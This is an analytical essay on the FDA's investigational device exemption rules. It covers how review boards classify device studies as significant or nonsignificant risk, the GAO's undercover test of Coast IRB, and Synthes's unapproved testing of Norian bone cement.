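Many of the 190 comments came from industry, academics and private practitioners. The FDA observed in the May 1978 proposal that none came from groups representing consumers or patients, and it invited such groups to take part. Public Citizen's Health Research Group sent its comments on December 14, 1978, three months after the closing date printed in the proposal. It argued that the imbalance had swayed the Commissioner, and called the new version a "dramatic retreat" from the protections of 1976.

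The group accepted a quicker review instead of a full one for experiments with minimal risk, and agreed that research costs should stay reasonable. For studies with significant risks, it wanted five protections: the subject's informed consent, the board's review, the investigator's responsibilities, the sponsor's monitoring and a thorough FDA review.

Public Citizen first complained that the notice contained too little for the FDA to make an independent judgment. The board had to state its assessment of the risk but not its reasoning, its evidence or any member's dissent. The sponsor did not have to enclose the consent forms, describe how it made the device or report whether another board had rejected a similar study. Public Citizen warned that if a sponsor and a "compliant" board agreed to call an implant low-risk, the FDA might never learn what chemicals the implant contained. The group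 asked the agency to fix each defect or abandon the notice procedure.

Public Citizen also wanted to bring back the 1976 line for class III devices. With a fixed line, sponsors and boards don't have to assess risk, and nobody can argue their way around it. But this one would have required full applications for harmless new devices that are in class III only by default, and by itself it would have missed dangerous new uses of class II devices. The FDA had the better argument about where to draw the line, but Public Citizen was right that a self-interested sponsor can exploit a line based on judgment.

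The group mostly approved of the FDA's draft definition of substantial risk. It urged the agency to keep "moderate personal discomfort" despite industry's objections, and to delete "extensive" before "outpatient medical care" because a sponsor could use the word to underclassify a hazardous study.

The other objections to the proposal's scope concerned studies that would escape review altogether:

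- **Diagnostic devices.** The 1978 proposal introduced the diagnostic exemption. The FDA had worried that investigators would draw extra blood for experiments, but commenters replied that doctors often take a surplus anyway to avoid a second draw. Public Citizen objected that the exemption seemed to cover experimental heart and brain monitors, and wanted every vital device kept under the rule.
- **Custom devices.** The group called this exemption the "Super Coil" exemption, after a plastic strip that its inventor, Harvey Karman, used to induce abortions in 1972. Public Citizen said that the device caused complications in 60 percent of one group of patients. It pointed out that the proposal didn't specify who would decide whether a device qualified, and that a doctor who starts using an untested device is by definition finding out whether it is safe.
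- **Exports.** The FDA had dropped, without explanation, a requirement that sponsors testing devices abroad meet the same conditions as at home.
- **Waivers.** The proposal let the FDA waive committee review if it thought the review unnecessary, although the statute allowed an exception only where no committee existed or its process was inadequate.

Public Citizen also argued, in discussing custom devices, that the FDA may vary the statute's conditions but not abolish them. The same reasoning would apply to an ordinary low-risk study whose sponsor sends the FDA nothing.

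The remaining comments dealt with studies already before the FDA. Public Citizen wanted to end the agency's discretion to approve applications with serious defects, reverse the burden of proof when the FDA considered withdrawing an exemption, and give review boards the safety reports that would go only to the agency and investigators under the proposal.

Public Citizen said in a covering letter to the FDA Commissioner that the head of the agency's device bureau was reportedly moving to weaken the rules further. It wrote to Representative Henry Waxman the same day and asked for congressional hearings.

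### What the final rule changed

The FDA published the final rule on January 18, 1980, more than three years after the statutory deadline, and it took effect on July 16. The rule had two tracks instead of four and, for the first time, separated them by "significant risk". Every significant-risk study needed a full application, including studies of nonvital devices that the 1978 proposal would have allowed with only a notice. This met Public Citizen's complaint for the more dangerous studies. For the other studies, the FDA removed the notice requirement instead of improving the notice.

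The statute still called for an application, and the final rule met this requirement, at least in form, by treating a nonsignificant-risk study as already having an approved one. The FDA's power to vary its conditions supports this solution, while Public Citizen's argument about abolishing requirements weakens it. A court might have accepted either argument.

The rule as published in January required sponsors of nonsignificant-risk studies to send the FDA progress reports, so the agency would have learned of most such studies within a year of their start. The FDA deleted the requirement on September 5, in *Investigational Device Exemptions; OMB Approval and Effective Dates* (1980), as one of several minor corrections. It explained that it had never intended to collect these reports, because the studies were "regulated principally by IRB's". It made the change immediately and invited comments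 afterwards.

The rule in force today, as eCFR publishes it, shows which of Public Citizen's requests the FDA met:

| Public Citizen's request | The rule today |
|---|---|
| Full applications for all class III devices | Not adopted |
| Keep diagnostic devices that are vital to care under the rule | Exemption remains, with an added condition about risky sampling |
| Cover custom devices | Exemption remains, unless someone is gathering safety or effectiveness data for commercial sale |
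| Send boards reports on adverse effects, progress and returned devices | Adopted |
| Do not waive anything the statute requires | Adopted |
| Require the FDA to act on defective applications | FDA may refuse them but need not |
| Send the FDA any dissents by board members | Not adopted |

Public Citizen may also have won its point about the burden of proof. The 1978 proposal let the FDA leave an exemption in place unless it concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits. By September 1980, the FDA could withdraw approval if it had reason to believe that the benefits and the expected knowledge did not outweigh the risks. These matches don't prove that Public Citizen caused the changes, since others could have asked for the same things. But the group fairly clearly had the most success on what boards should be told and the least on which studies could go ahead without FDA review.

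The FDA soon treated the arrangement as a model. In a September notice, the FDA (1981) explained why a committee could oversee certain studies whose only known safety problem was radiation. It cited the IDE rule as an example of exempting studies from FDA review according to their risk to subjects.

### The 1981 rules on consent and review boards

The 1980 rule relied on review boards and informed consent before the FDA had finished its general regulations on either, which it issued on January 27, 1981. The new rule on boards matched the parent department's requirements for how boards are structured and work, so a hospital's board could apply one set of procedures to both the FDA's and the department's studies.

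The consent rule also amended part 812. The 1978 device proposal had its own consent requirements, which the amendment presumably replaced with the general ones. The amendment did not change the distinction between significant and nonsignificant risk.

The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1981) extended the device statute's standard of consent to the other products the agency regulates. The 1962 drug law had let an investigator skip consent if obtaining it was not feasible or if the investigator judged it contrary to the subject's interests. The device law had no such general exception. One commenter defended a doctor's "therapeutic privilege" to withhold information that might frighten patients away from a useful treatment. The FDA rejected the argument, noting that patients who depend on the doctor proposing the experiment may need more information than healthy volunteers.

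This strengthened one of the protections that a nonsignificant-risk study keeps. It did not help when a study was wrongly classified, because subjects typically learn of the risks from a form based on the sponsor's account. If the sponsor and the board have both overlooked a serious danger, the form will probably omit it too.

### What a review board knows, and what it lacks

The FDA argued for local review in its August 1978 proposal on review boards. It reasoned that a local committee knows the investigators, the patients and the study site, and can judge local conditions. The committee can also apply the community's ethical standards, which the FDA thought would be difficult for a central federal reviewer. Finally, the committee can monitor the study and stop it if the investigator departs from the plan.

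These are real advantages for approving and supervising research. A hospital's board might know things that the FDA would not find in an application, such as that the surgeon proposing the leg-cuff study already has more trials than she can manage, or that the night staff seldom have time for extra scans.

Local knowledge contributes less to the risk determination. Whether the cuff could push a clot toward a patient's lungs depends mainly on how the device works and who wears it, so the answer should be nearly the same in Boston and Houston. Someone who has studied many similar devices and seen how they failed is best placed to answer, and is more likely to work at the FDA than to sit on a hospital committee. The FDA's arguments for local boards therefore better support letting boards help decide whether a study should go ahead than letting them make the final decision on its classification.

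Public Citizen's best evidence was about this gap. Medical Workshop USA, an importer of plastic lenses that surgeons implant in the eye, applied for an exemption in early 1978. Lenses were the only devices for which the FDA already had exemption procedures in effect. The company planned to sterilize its lenses with sodium hydroxide, a liquid chemical, although the device bureau's guidelines favored a gas. Two other companies' lenses had caused contamination outbreaks involving the same liquid method. The outbreaks seriously damaged many patients' sight, and in at least five cases a surgeon removed the eyeball.

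According to Public Citizen, the boards overseeing the study apparently did not know about these outbreaks or the guidelines. The FDA refused the application, the company wrote another unacceptable plan, and the boards approved that one too. More than a thousand boards were then reviewing lens studies across the country, but information about one company's failures had not reached the boards reviewing another company's studies.

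The account comes from an advocate and concerns one company, so it cannot show how often boards made such mistakes. It also concerns approval rather than classification, and under the final rule an eye implant with this history would clearly be significant-risk and go to the FDA for review. The example is more troubling for a device that looks harmless, because a board that doesn't know the missing fact may have no reason to think the study dangerous.

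Boards also had a weaker claim to independence than the FDA's description suggests. The agency listed independence from competing interests among their benefits, but a typical board belonged to the institution that employed the investigator. The FDA's parent department had tried to limit this problem in research it funded by requiring at least one outside member and by not letting an institution's officers overrule a board's refusal. The FDA also had reason for caution in making boards the main check because it knew of doubts about the system. The same proposal cited a 1976 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, whose title stated that federal control of drug testing was not adequately protecting test subjects. One chapter of the report recommended improvements to institutional review.

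The FDA could have let sponsors make the first decision but asked for a one-page notice of every nonsignificant-risk study, with the board's reasons attached. Sponsors could still have started at once. The FDA estimated in 2019 that 356 sponsors kept records for such studies, which would mean about seven notices a week, and it could check a sample. Busy FDA reviewers might never read the notices, and boards might wrongly assume that the FDA had reviewed a study because a notice was filed. But even if no one read the notices when they arrived, the FDA could use them to count these studies and to find earlier studies of a device that began to cause injuries.

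### From local to central boards

Congress removed the word "local" from section 520(g) in December 2016, through the 21st Century Cures Act. The change allowed one central board to review a device study at hospitals across the country, which saves the sponsor from repeating the review at every site.

In 1978 Public Citizen had relied on the word "local" to demand more review. The FDA had proposed allowing a waiver for some studies conducted outside institutions that had a board. Public Citizen argued that "local" referred to a city or county, so an adequate board anywhere in the area had to review every device study there. The 2016 law removed the basis for that reading.

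The use of central boards also weakened the FDA's original case for relying on boards. A central board may never have met the investigators or visited the hospital, so it lacks much of the local knowledge that the agency praised. It may have some of the knowledge that Medical Workshop's boards lacked, because a board that reviews many studies of similar devices can remember which sterilization method went wrong. But it learns mainly from the sponsors that submit studies to it, and it cannot see the FDA's confidential files on their competitors.

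## How well do review boards catch a wrong classification?

The error rate of review boards' risk determinations is unknown. The most direct evidence is an undercover test in which three boards received the same dangerous, fictitious study and one approved it unanimously. FDA inspections and warning letters add some evidence, but they mostly concern whether boards followed procedure, not whether their determinations were correct.

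### A fictitious device and three boards

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, ran the test between January 2008 and March 2009 for a House subcommittee. Kutz, who headed the GAO's forensic audits, described it in his testimony, *Human Subjects Research* (2009). His investigators invented a device company with a mailbox for an address, a researcher with a false résumé and a forged medical license, and a device with no test history. They wrote the protocol from material on the internet and deliberately left parts vague. The device was supposed to help women heal after surgery, and it matched several of the FDA's published examples of significant risk. Katsnelson, in *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, reported that the investigators called the device Adhesiabloc and based it on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market because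 of adverse events.

The investigators also obtained a federal credential for the company. They registered a fictitious review board with the Department of Health and Human Services, then named that board in an application for an "assurance", the promise to follow federal research rules that an institution must make before receiving federal money. The department approved the application, and the investigators put the assurance number on the company's website. Representatives of one of the real boards later said the number had made the company more credible.

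The three real boards were independent IRBs, which review studies under contract. The investigators searched online and chose three that seemed to require less initial paperwork than others. They communicated with all three by e-mail or fax.

| Board | What it asked for | How it described the study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast IRB, of Colorado Springs | A consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could follow | "probably very safe" | Approved, 7 votes to 0 |
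| Second board | Results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned | "awful" and "junk" | Refused the initial proposal |
| Third board | The diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions, and details of timing and locations | "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" | Refused the initial proposal |

The manager of the second board worried that the device could cause infection and even sepsis. A member of the third board, who said he had reviewed protocols there for 15 years, found no evidence that the device was safe to implant. The investigators lacked the expertise to answer the two boards' questions, so they withdrew the protocol from both.

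### Why Coast approved it

The investigators told Coast that the FDA had already cleared Adhesiabloc as substantially equivalent to a device on the market. The board recorded in its minutes that a risk assessment "is not required" for that reason. A genuine clearance can exempt a study from the IDE rule, but nobody at Coast checked the claim, and a search of the FDA's online database would have found none.

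Even with a genuine clearance, the board would have had to compare the study with the device's labeling. The FDA later found that Coast had failed to determine whether the rule applied.

Coast never decided whether the device posed a significant risk, although people often describe the test as proof that a board mistook a significant-risk device for a safe one. It accepted a false claim that the device was exempt, so it did not have to assess how much harm the device could do. The phrase "probably very safe" suggests that the members had some opinion about the danger, but they had not seen the animal studies or any other evidence of safety.

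The two boards that refused did not detect the fraud either, as none of the three questioned the résumé or the license. The two refused because the protocol gave too little evidence of safety, which a board should notice whether or not the sponsor is honest. The comparison with Coast may not be quite fair, because Kutz mentioned the false clearance only in connection with Coast, and it is unclear whether the other two boards received the same reassurance.

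### Coast's defense

Coast itself discovered the fraud, about four months after the approval. Medical Device Daily (2009) reported the company's defense at the House hearing that March, and an earlier article there described the discovery. After the subcommittee asked Coast for its documents on the Adhesiabloc study, Daniel Dueber, the chief executive, wondered why Congress had picked that study and began investigating on March 5. He learned that the device had no clearance and confirmed this with the FDA. His staff then found that none of the three doctors behind the study was registered in Virginia or Maryland, and that the company's address and telephone numbers were false.

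Dueber argued that the board had no reason to suspect fraud, because Coast had never encountered it from a real sponsor and the regulations do not require a board to check an applicant's credentials. His argument is reasonable up to a point. The other two boards did not check credentials either, and the FDA did not include that omission in its later list of failures.

He also said that the study had looked like an unremarkable, low-risk trial. This is much harder to accept, because two boards read the same protocol and thought it was dangerous. And once Dueber had a reason to look, he quickly found that the clearance was false.

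Coast also objected to the GAO's conduct. It said the investigators had committed mail and wire fraud and had broken Virginia law by forging the license, and its lawyer argued that the operation violated the separation of powers. Congress and the GAO disputed this, but the legality of the test has no bearing on the quality of the review.

The company added that no patient in a trial it oversaw had suffered serious physical harm. The FDA did not contradict this. In April it said it had no specific knowledge that any of Coast's other studies lacked adequate protection, and it called its action precautionary.

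### The FDA's response

On April 14, 2009 the FDA sent Coast a warning letter. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) lists five failures. Coast had not:

- determined that the study minimized the risks to subjects
- determined that those risks were reasonable in relation to the benefits and the expected knowledge
- determined whether the IDE rule applied, or made a risk determination
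- ensured that the consent form contained the basic elements
- demonstrated that it could judge research against the law and professional standards

Coast agreed not to review new FDA-regulated studies or let new subjects into existing ones, but the FDA allowed subjects already enrolled to continue. Coast was overseeing about 300 studies by some 3,000 investigators. Several large customers then left, and by April 28 the company had decided to close, according to *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009).

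The FDA inspected Coast in July 2007, and its *Warning Letter* (2008) followed in March 2008. Katsnelson reported that the letter concerned the rules on expedited review. Coast approved Adhesiabloc roughly eight months after the letter. The inspection and warning were therefore not enough to make the board careful about device studies, although the warning was about a different fault.

### What the test can and cannot show

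The GAO showed that a functioning board could unanimously approve a study that should have gone to the FDA. The board, Coast, had approved drug trials for major pharmaceutical companies, and the department's website linked it to the assurances of more than 70 researchers.

The test cannot show how common such boards are. Even if the GAO had picked the three boards at random, the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent (the exact 95 percent confidence interval for one approval in three). The GAO did not pick at random, and boards that demand little paperwork may also ask fewer questions later. Its choice probably made a bad approval more likely than a random choice would have, though two of the three boards still refused.

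The forged clearance also limits what the result shows. Most sponsors who misclassify a study probably believe what they tell the board. An honest sponsor would have disclosed that the device had no clearance, and Coast would then have had to make a risk determination, which it might have got right.

On the other hand, the GAO's investigators were less persuasive than a real company would be. They knew little about the subject and gave up when a board asked for animal data. A company would have data, staff who can answer questions, and a sincere argument that its device is safe. A board that would have caught Adhesiabloc could still accept a plausible argument from a competent company that underestimates its device's risk. The GAO's test did not measure how often that happens, though it is the more likely kind of error.

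Experts who spoke to Katsnelson disagreed about how typical Coast was. Paul Goebel, a former FDA official who had also worked for an independent board, described a small number of careful boards and others that work fast and take the applicant's word. Currien MacDonald, the medical director of another independent board, said it was not valid to see Coast as typical. Adil Shamoo, a biochemist who studies the protection of research subjects, supposed that a tenth of boards might be bad, but he had no measurement to support that figure.

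### Trying another board

A sponsor whose study meets resistance from one review board can take it to another, a practice members of Congress called "IRB shopping". GAO investigators did this openly. O'Reilly (2009), in *IRB disclosure policies, review procedures found lacking*, quoted Kutz as saying that the investigators had told boards they were "shopping for an IRB to give us a quick turnaround on a new device".

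Suppose that each board has a probability p of wrongly approving a particular study, and that the boards decide independently. The probability that all of k boards refuse is (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one approves is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.1 and the sponsor tries three boards, this is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. A study with one chance in ten at any single board would have better than one chance in four. These numbers are hypothetical, as are those in the table:

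| Chance that one board wrongly approves | Three boards | Five boards | Seven boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 30% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 52% |
| 30% | 66% | 83% | 92% |

In the leg-cuff study at several hospitals, each additional board added a chance of catching the error. But if a sponsor needs only one board's approval for the whole study, asking more boards makes it more likely that one will approve.

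Real boards read much the same file, so their decisions would not be independent. A danger that is obvious to one will probably be obvious to the next, which lowers the sponsor's chances below those in the table. But the sponsor can choose boards with a reputation for speed and improve the file after each refusal. When the second board asked for animal results, the GAO learned exactly what was missing.

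Shopping among independent boards may not take long. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) described a small sample of boards in which two independent boards reported taking about three weeks from submission to final approval, and two boards affiliated with research institutions about 18 weeks. At that pace, a sponsor could go through three independent boards in succession in about nine weeks, half the time one affiliated board would need. The sample is too small to generalize from. A larger study that GAO cited found averages of about 25 days for government boards and 44 days for university boards.

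Nobody seems to know how often sponsors try a second board, and doing so is not always an abuse. The first board may have been too slow or too cautious, or the sponsor may have fixed the fault. If a board wrongly finds a harmless device significant-risk, a second opinion may save a useful study.

### Whether withdrawing avoids the report

The GAO withdrew its protocol after two boards had turned it down. Whether a real sponsor who did the same would owe the FDA the five-day report of a significant-risk finding depends on what the board has done by the time the sponsor withdraws:

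| What happens at the first board | Must the sponsor report it to the FDA? |
|---|---|
| The board asks for more data, and the sponsor withdraws before a vote | No, because the board has not made a finding |
| The board rejects the study as unsafe without classifying it | Apparently not, because a refusal is not a finding of significant risk |
| The board finds significant risk, and the sponsor then withdraws | Yes, because the five days run from when the sponsor learns of the finding |
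| The sponsor claimed an exemption, and the board finds significant risk | Unclear, because the sponsor never proposed nonsignificant risk |

Sponsors can easily withdraw in time to avoid the report, since a list of hard questions from the board is usually enough warning. A board could make this harder by classifying each device study at the start of its discussion, as Michigan State's policy requires, but a sponsor can still withdraw before the meeting.

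The sponsor also does not have to tell a new board what an earlier board decided. An IDE application must list the boards' decisions, but the abbreviated requirements have no similar rule. Public Citizen had criticized this omission in the 1978 proposal. In 2002 the FDA considered making sponsors and investigators disclose earlier reviews to a new board, but later abandoned the idea.

Disclosing an earlier board's refusal would be almost no burden to a sponsor. A board that knows of a refusal can ask for the reasons and judge them. The main argument against disclosure is that the second board might simply defer to the first, which would let one overcautious committee block a study everywhere. But Coast would at least have had reason to ask why another board thought the device risky.

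### Fees and conflicts of interest

A company that runs an independent review board may profit from each review. Bart Stupak, the subcommittee's chairman, said that Coast seemed more concerned with its finances than with patients. Coast's website advertised the speed of its reviews, which fits his accusation, but it also advertised a "triple check" for quality.

Payment cannot be the whole explanation, because the two boards that refused Adhesiabloc were also independent. They presumably had the same reason to please a customer, but they still asked difficult questions. A board's reputation also has commercial value, as Coast's collapse shows. Its customers left within weeks of the scandal, although they might never have learned of its carelessness without an undercover test.

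In the GAO's 2023 report, three experts said that for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve a protocol, and to do so quickly, to satisfy a client. Other interviewees credited private investment with better training and better-resourced staff. Boards in the GAO's sample described safeguards such as barring staff responsible for winning business from sitting on the board and keeping investors from seeing the protocols. Some of the experts said there is a lack of evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions or better protection.

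Boards at hospitals and universities have their own conflict of interest because their institutions earn money and prestige from research. Individual members may also have ties to a sponsor. The rules bar these members from taking part in the review, but O'Reilly reported a survey of 107 board chairs in which 27.4 percent said that their boards did not require members to disclose financial conflicts. The chairs said that members with conflicts never voted, but 20 percent of members in a companion survey said that they always voted despite a personal conflict, so the chairs were apparently unaware of these votes. A 2015 study that the GAO cited found that 20 percent of members with conflicts did not always disclose them, down from 45 percent a decade earlier, but 25 percent had still voted on a protocol in which they had a conflict.

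The independent boards' share of research on investigational drugs rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021. Two companies with private equity backing, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92 percent of that 2021 share. These figures exclude device studies, for which the GAO had no comparable data. FDA officials also cautioned that the pandemic had restricted research at hospitals and universities in 2020 and 2021.

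*Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* (2026), a brief from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that campaigns for policy reform, argues that private equity can create conflicts of interest that affect reviews. That is plausible, but consolidation should also make it harder for a sponsor to shop for another board after a refusal. The GAO estimated that only 19 organizations still ran independent boards at the time of its review. However, if one of the two large companies adopts a careless practice, the mistake will affect far more studies than Coast's 300.

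### What inspectors look for

FDA inspections are the only routine outside check on how boards handle device studies. The agency completed 1,599 inspections from fiscal year 2010 through 2021, an average of about 133 a year. That annual average covers roughly 13 percent of the organizations that run boards, so each would be inspected about every eight years on average. Inspections fell to 52 in 2020 and 20 in 2021, when the pandemic limited travel.

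In 96 percent of the inspections, the FDA found nothing objectionable or nothing serious enough for regulatory action. It reached its most serious finding in 68 inspections, or 4 percent. The rate was 7 percent for independent boards and 10 percent for boards that belong to private organizations such as businesses and research foundations.

These results are weak evidence that boards seldom make mistakes, because the FDA's inspectors usually look at only a few studies. According to the GAO, they review up to three protocols per inspection, along with written procedures, membership lists and up to a year of minutes. At 133 inspections a year, that is at most about 400 protocols, many of which must be for drugs.

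The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees research that the health department supports, does far fewer inspections than the FDA but looks at 30 to 50 studies in each. Over the same years, it found noncompliance involving the board's conduct in 42 percent of its 88 inspections, and in 52 percent of the routine ones. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the FDA's 4 percent counts only the worst cases and the other office counts any violation. Still, the difference is a reason not to use the FDA's figure as a measure of how well boards work.

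The GAO found that inadequate minutes and missing written procedures were also the most common theme of the warning and restriction letters the FDA sent after inspections from 2010 to 2021. It did not report how many of those letters concerned risk determinations.

FDA's *Center for Devices and Radiological Health 2001*, a summary of the device center's enforcement that year, reports that St. Mary's Medical Center in San Francisco received a warning letter because its board had no procedure for deciding which device studies were significant-risk. A 2009 letter to Coast cited the lack of any determination. Both boards had skipped a step, which an inspector can see from the file. A board that recorded a wrong determination with reasons would look fully compliant unless the inspector disagreed with the reasons.

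The FDA has since reconsidered which boards to inspect. An FDA assessment completed in May 2024 found that independent boards reviewed about half of FDA-regulated clinical research but made up less than 5 percent of the boards the agency selected for inspection, according to GAO's web page tracking the recommendations from its 2023 report. Independent boards are only about 2 percent of all registered boards, so the FDA was not ignoring them as a group, but it was paying too little attention to how many studies each one handles.

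The agency now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years, with no fixed schedule for the others. Inspecting every board that often would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as the agency has the resources for. Reviewers at a small hospital that seldom sees a device study may therefore go a long time before anyone checks their work.

The alternative is for boards to report their own violations, which Arnold Ventures says federal agencies largely rely on. Self-reporting can work for a missed meeting or a lost file, but it cannot reveal a wrong classification, because a board that knew the classification was wrong would presumably have changed it.

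### Written procedures

St. Mary's had no procedure for risk determinations, but having one does not guarantee the right answer. Florida State's procedure, for example, is to question the researcher, which would be useful if the researcher were honest. But a researcher with a forged clearance would say that the FDA had cleared the device, and the procedure would work only if someone checked that claim.

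Michigan State's policy requires more than the IDE rule, which does not specify how a board should reason or what evidence it should ask for. But the policy does not require a determination for an exempt study, so a board could have accepted the same false claim that Coast accepted without violating the policy.

The most useful addition would be a rule that staff verify any clearance the sponsor cites and compare its labeling with the protocol. Verifying the clearance takes a few minutes with a public database. After the test, Coast changed its procedures to verify licenses and the existence of companies. Those checks guard against fraud but would not catch a cleared device in an unapproved use.

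### Why nobody knows the error rate

Calculating how often boards misclassify studies would require a sample of their decisions and a reliable judgment of which were wrong. The FDA receives neither for nonsignificant-risk studies, because sponsors have to report a classification only when a board rejects it.

Little is known about how well boards work in general, either. In 2023 the GAO cited four reviews of published research or assessment tools, none of which found a validated measure of how well boards protect subjects. Such protection is hard to measure partly because a subject's safety also depends on the sponsor, the investigator and the hospital, so the board may not be the reason a trial had no injuries. Boards tend to measure what they can count, such as the time a review takes.

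In the GAO's 2009 test, one board unanimously approved a protocol that another board, according to a member, unanimously rejected. One protocol and three boards are too few to estimate how often boards disagree, and disagreement alone would not establish which board was right.

In 2023, the GAO recommended that the health department and the FDA bring people together to find, and possibly use, ways of measuring review boards' effectiveness. Options included audits of board meetings by other boards, surveys of research subjects, and mock protocols. The department held discussions in 2023 and 2024, and the GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented, while noting that the department had not adopted any new approach.

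Mock protocols would test risk determinations better than most other board decisions, because the FDA has already published the right answer for many devices and could rule on others beforehand. Boards could receive a mixture of significant-risk, nonsignificant-risk and exempt studies, so that none could score well by calling every study significant-risk. If the true error rate on a given study were about 10 percent, a random sample of roughly 140 of the approximately 1,480 U.S. boards that review FDA-regulated research would measure it to within 5 percentage points. Boards that knew they were being tested would probably be more careful than usual, so the result would probably understate their ordinary error rate.

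## What happens when a company tests a device without an exemption?

The IDE rule's checks begin only when someone recognizes that a study is taking place. A company that regards its work as market research, product improvement or help for surgeons has no reason to write to a review board or the FDA. Federal prosecutors charged two large device makers, C.R. Bard in 1993 and Synthes in 2009, with testing devices on patients without the required exemption. Both pleaded guilty, and people at both companies had raised doubts before the testing stopped.

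### Testing a change to a device

Consumer preference tests and tests of modifications or combinations of marketed devices qualify for the exemption in section 812.2(c)(4) of the eCFR only if they are not "for the purpose of determining safety or effectiveness" and do not put subjects at risk.

Suppose the leg-cuff company has clearance to sell its cuff for sore calves and wants to try a softer lining. It could ask runners which of two linings feels better if it already knows that neither irritates the skin. If it counted blisters to learn whether the new lining is gentler, it would be measuring safety and would lose the exemption. It could probably still run it as a nonsignificant-risk study, with a board's approval.

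A test can also fail only the condition about risk. For example, the company might ask nurses whether they prefer a new control screen while the pump runs on patients. Its aim would be to learn their preference, but a fault in the new software could overinflate the cuff.

The exemption's condition about risk is stricter than the test for nonsignificant risk because it isn't limited to serious harm. Its condition about purpose is more open to dispute and largely repeats the rule's definition of an investigation, which covers only research to determine a device's safety or effectiveness. A company that believes it is measuring neither will conclude that the rule doesn't apply to it, even without the exemption. The rule doesn't require the company to record that conclusion or tell anyone.

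A cleared device becomes presumptively class III if its maker gives it a new intended use or changes it in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, according to the *Government's Guilty Plea Memorandum*, which the U.S. Department of Justice filed in the Synthes case in July 2009. The maker can't rely on the old version's clearance.

### Why "test marketing" is banned

Companies often release a new product to a few customers before selling it widely. This is lawful for a cleared device as long as the release stays within the cleared uses. The prosecutors noted that Synthes used "test market" to mean a limited release to learn what customers preferred for approved uses.

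Without the IDE rule's ban on test marketing, a company could sell an unproven device to hundreds of doctors and describe the sales as research.

The harder cases involve a new use for a cleared device. A surgeon can use the device for a purpose that its labeling doesn't cover, known as "off-label" use, because the FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. The manufacturer may not promote that use. If it also gathers the surgeons' results to find out whether the use is safe, it is conducting an investigation, and the ban on test marketing applies. The company gains little by denying that the project is an investigation, because it would then be selling a device for a use that the FDA has not cleared.

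### The Norian bone cement

Synthes, which makes implants for broken bones, bought Norian, a small California company, in 1999. Norian made a calcium-based cement that gradually turns into bone, and the FDA had already allowed it to sell one version for the arm and another for the skull. Synthes saw a larger market in the spine. Older people with osteoporosis often suffer compression fractures of the vertebrae, about 700,000 a year in the United States by the prosecutors' estimate. In vertebroplasty, a surgeon injects cement through a needle to steady the broken bone. Surgeons mostly used acrylic cement for this.

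Most of what follows comes from the prosecutors' memorandum about John Walsh, a regulatory director at Synthes. In his plea agreement, Walsh accepted that the government could prove the central facts about the test market. The other details are what prosecutors said their evidence would show.

In February 2001 a surgeon used Norian cement on two patients with compression fractures, and both patients' blood pressure dropped dangerously. He had done about 50 such operations with acrylic cement without incident. If the choice of cement made no difference, the chance that the only two emergencies among 52 patients would both occur in the two who received Norian is about 1 in 1,300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because nobody would have made the comparison if the operations had gone well. The evidence was still a strong reason to investigate. Another surgeon told Synthes that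 it was critical to study the unhardened cement before anyone used it in live patients.

In November 2001 the spine division told senior managers that an IDE study followed by premarket approval would take 36 months and cost at least $1 million. Fortune's 2012 investigation, *Bad to the Bone*, quoted the minutes: "Decision made not to pursue an IDE study". Instead, the company planned to get a few sites to do 60 to 80 procedures and to help the surgeons publish their results.

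The minutes don't identify who made the decision. Prosecutors attributed it to Hansjörg Wyss, the chief executive and major shareholder, and a manager who attended the meeting told a grand jury that Wyss had said no to the study. Wyss declined to discuss the central issues with Fortune, and prosecutors never charged him.

The following month the FDA cleared one version of the cement, Norian SRS, for filling gaps in bone, including in the spine, but only gaps that did not affect the bone's stability. The label also prohibited mixing it with anything. Synthes then taught surgeons to mix it with barium sulfate, which makes cement visible on an X-ray, and inject it into fractured vertebrae. In December 2002 the FDA cleared a ready-mixed version, Norian XR, with a label warning that it was not intended for treating vertebral compression fractures. Synthes started training surgeons to treat those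 fractures with it in August 2003.

| Date | What Synthes learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | Two patients' blood pressure collapsed | Reported both events to the FDA and consulted surgeons |
| May and June 2002 | Small amounts of the cement caused large clots in blood, and clots formed in a pig's lungs | Began the SRS test market that summer |
| January 2003 | A patient died on the operating table | Did not report the death to the FDA |
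| July 2003 | Three serious events in about 34 operations | Continued with the XR test market |
| September 2003 | A second patient died | Sent the FDA a vague report and went on with a surgeon training course |
| January 2004 | A third patient died | Sent another vague report and did not recall the cement |

*Pa. firm to pay $23M for illegal bone cement tests*, an Associated Press report (Dale, 2010), put the number of patients at about 200. Fortune counted at least five deaths, which seems to include two in 2007 and 2009, after the test market.

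### What made the test market a study

The clearest evidence is the form that Synthes told its sales staff to fill in about each operation before they could reorder XR for a surgeon. They had to record whether the patient had osteoporosis, how old the fracture was, how far the bone had collapsed and how many vertebrae the surgeon had treated. Synthes would hardly have needed the age of the fracture just to learn whether surgeons liked the product. Walsh accepted that Synthes collected the data to assess how risky XR was for these fractures and to decide whether the risk was too high. The modification exemption does not cover testing for that purpose.

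Several people told the company so at the time. After the second death, a spine surgeon told Synthes he believed it had to go to the review board of every participating hospital because it was gathering information from the operations. Ken Lambert, a surgeon who had advised Synthes for decades, had warned in June 2002 that supplying the cement without a protocol amounted to human experimentation, and that the company's only defense seemed to be the study's small size. The small size would not have helped, because the rule defines an investigation as research involving "one or more subjects".

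If Synthes had disclosed the pig study and the 2001 emergencies, a review board would have had to consider both and could hardly have called the cement nonsignificant-risk. Synthes would then have had to apply to the FDA for an exemption. A formal study would also have required Synthes to tell the surgeons about any unanticipated death. At the August 2003 training, Synthes didn't mention the death that January.

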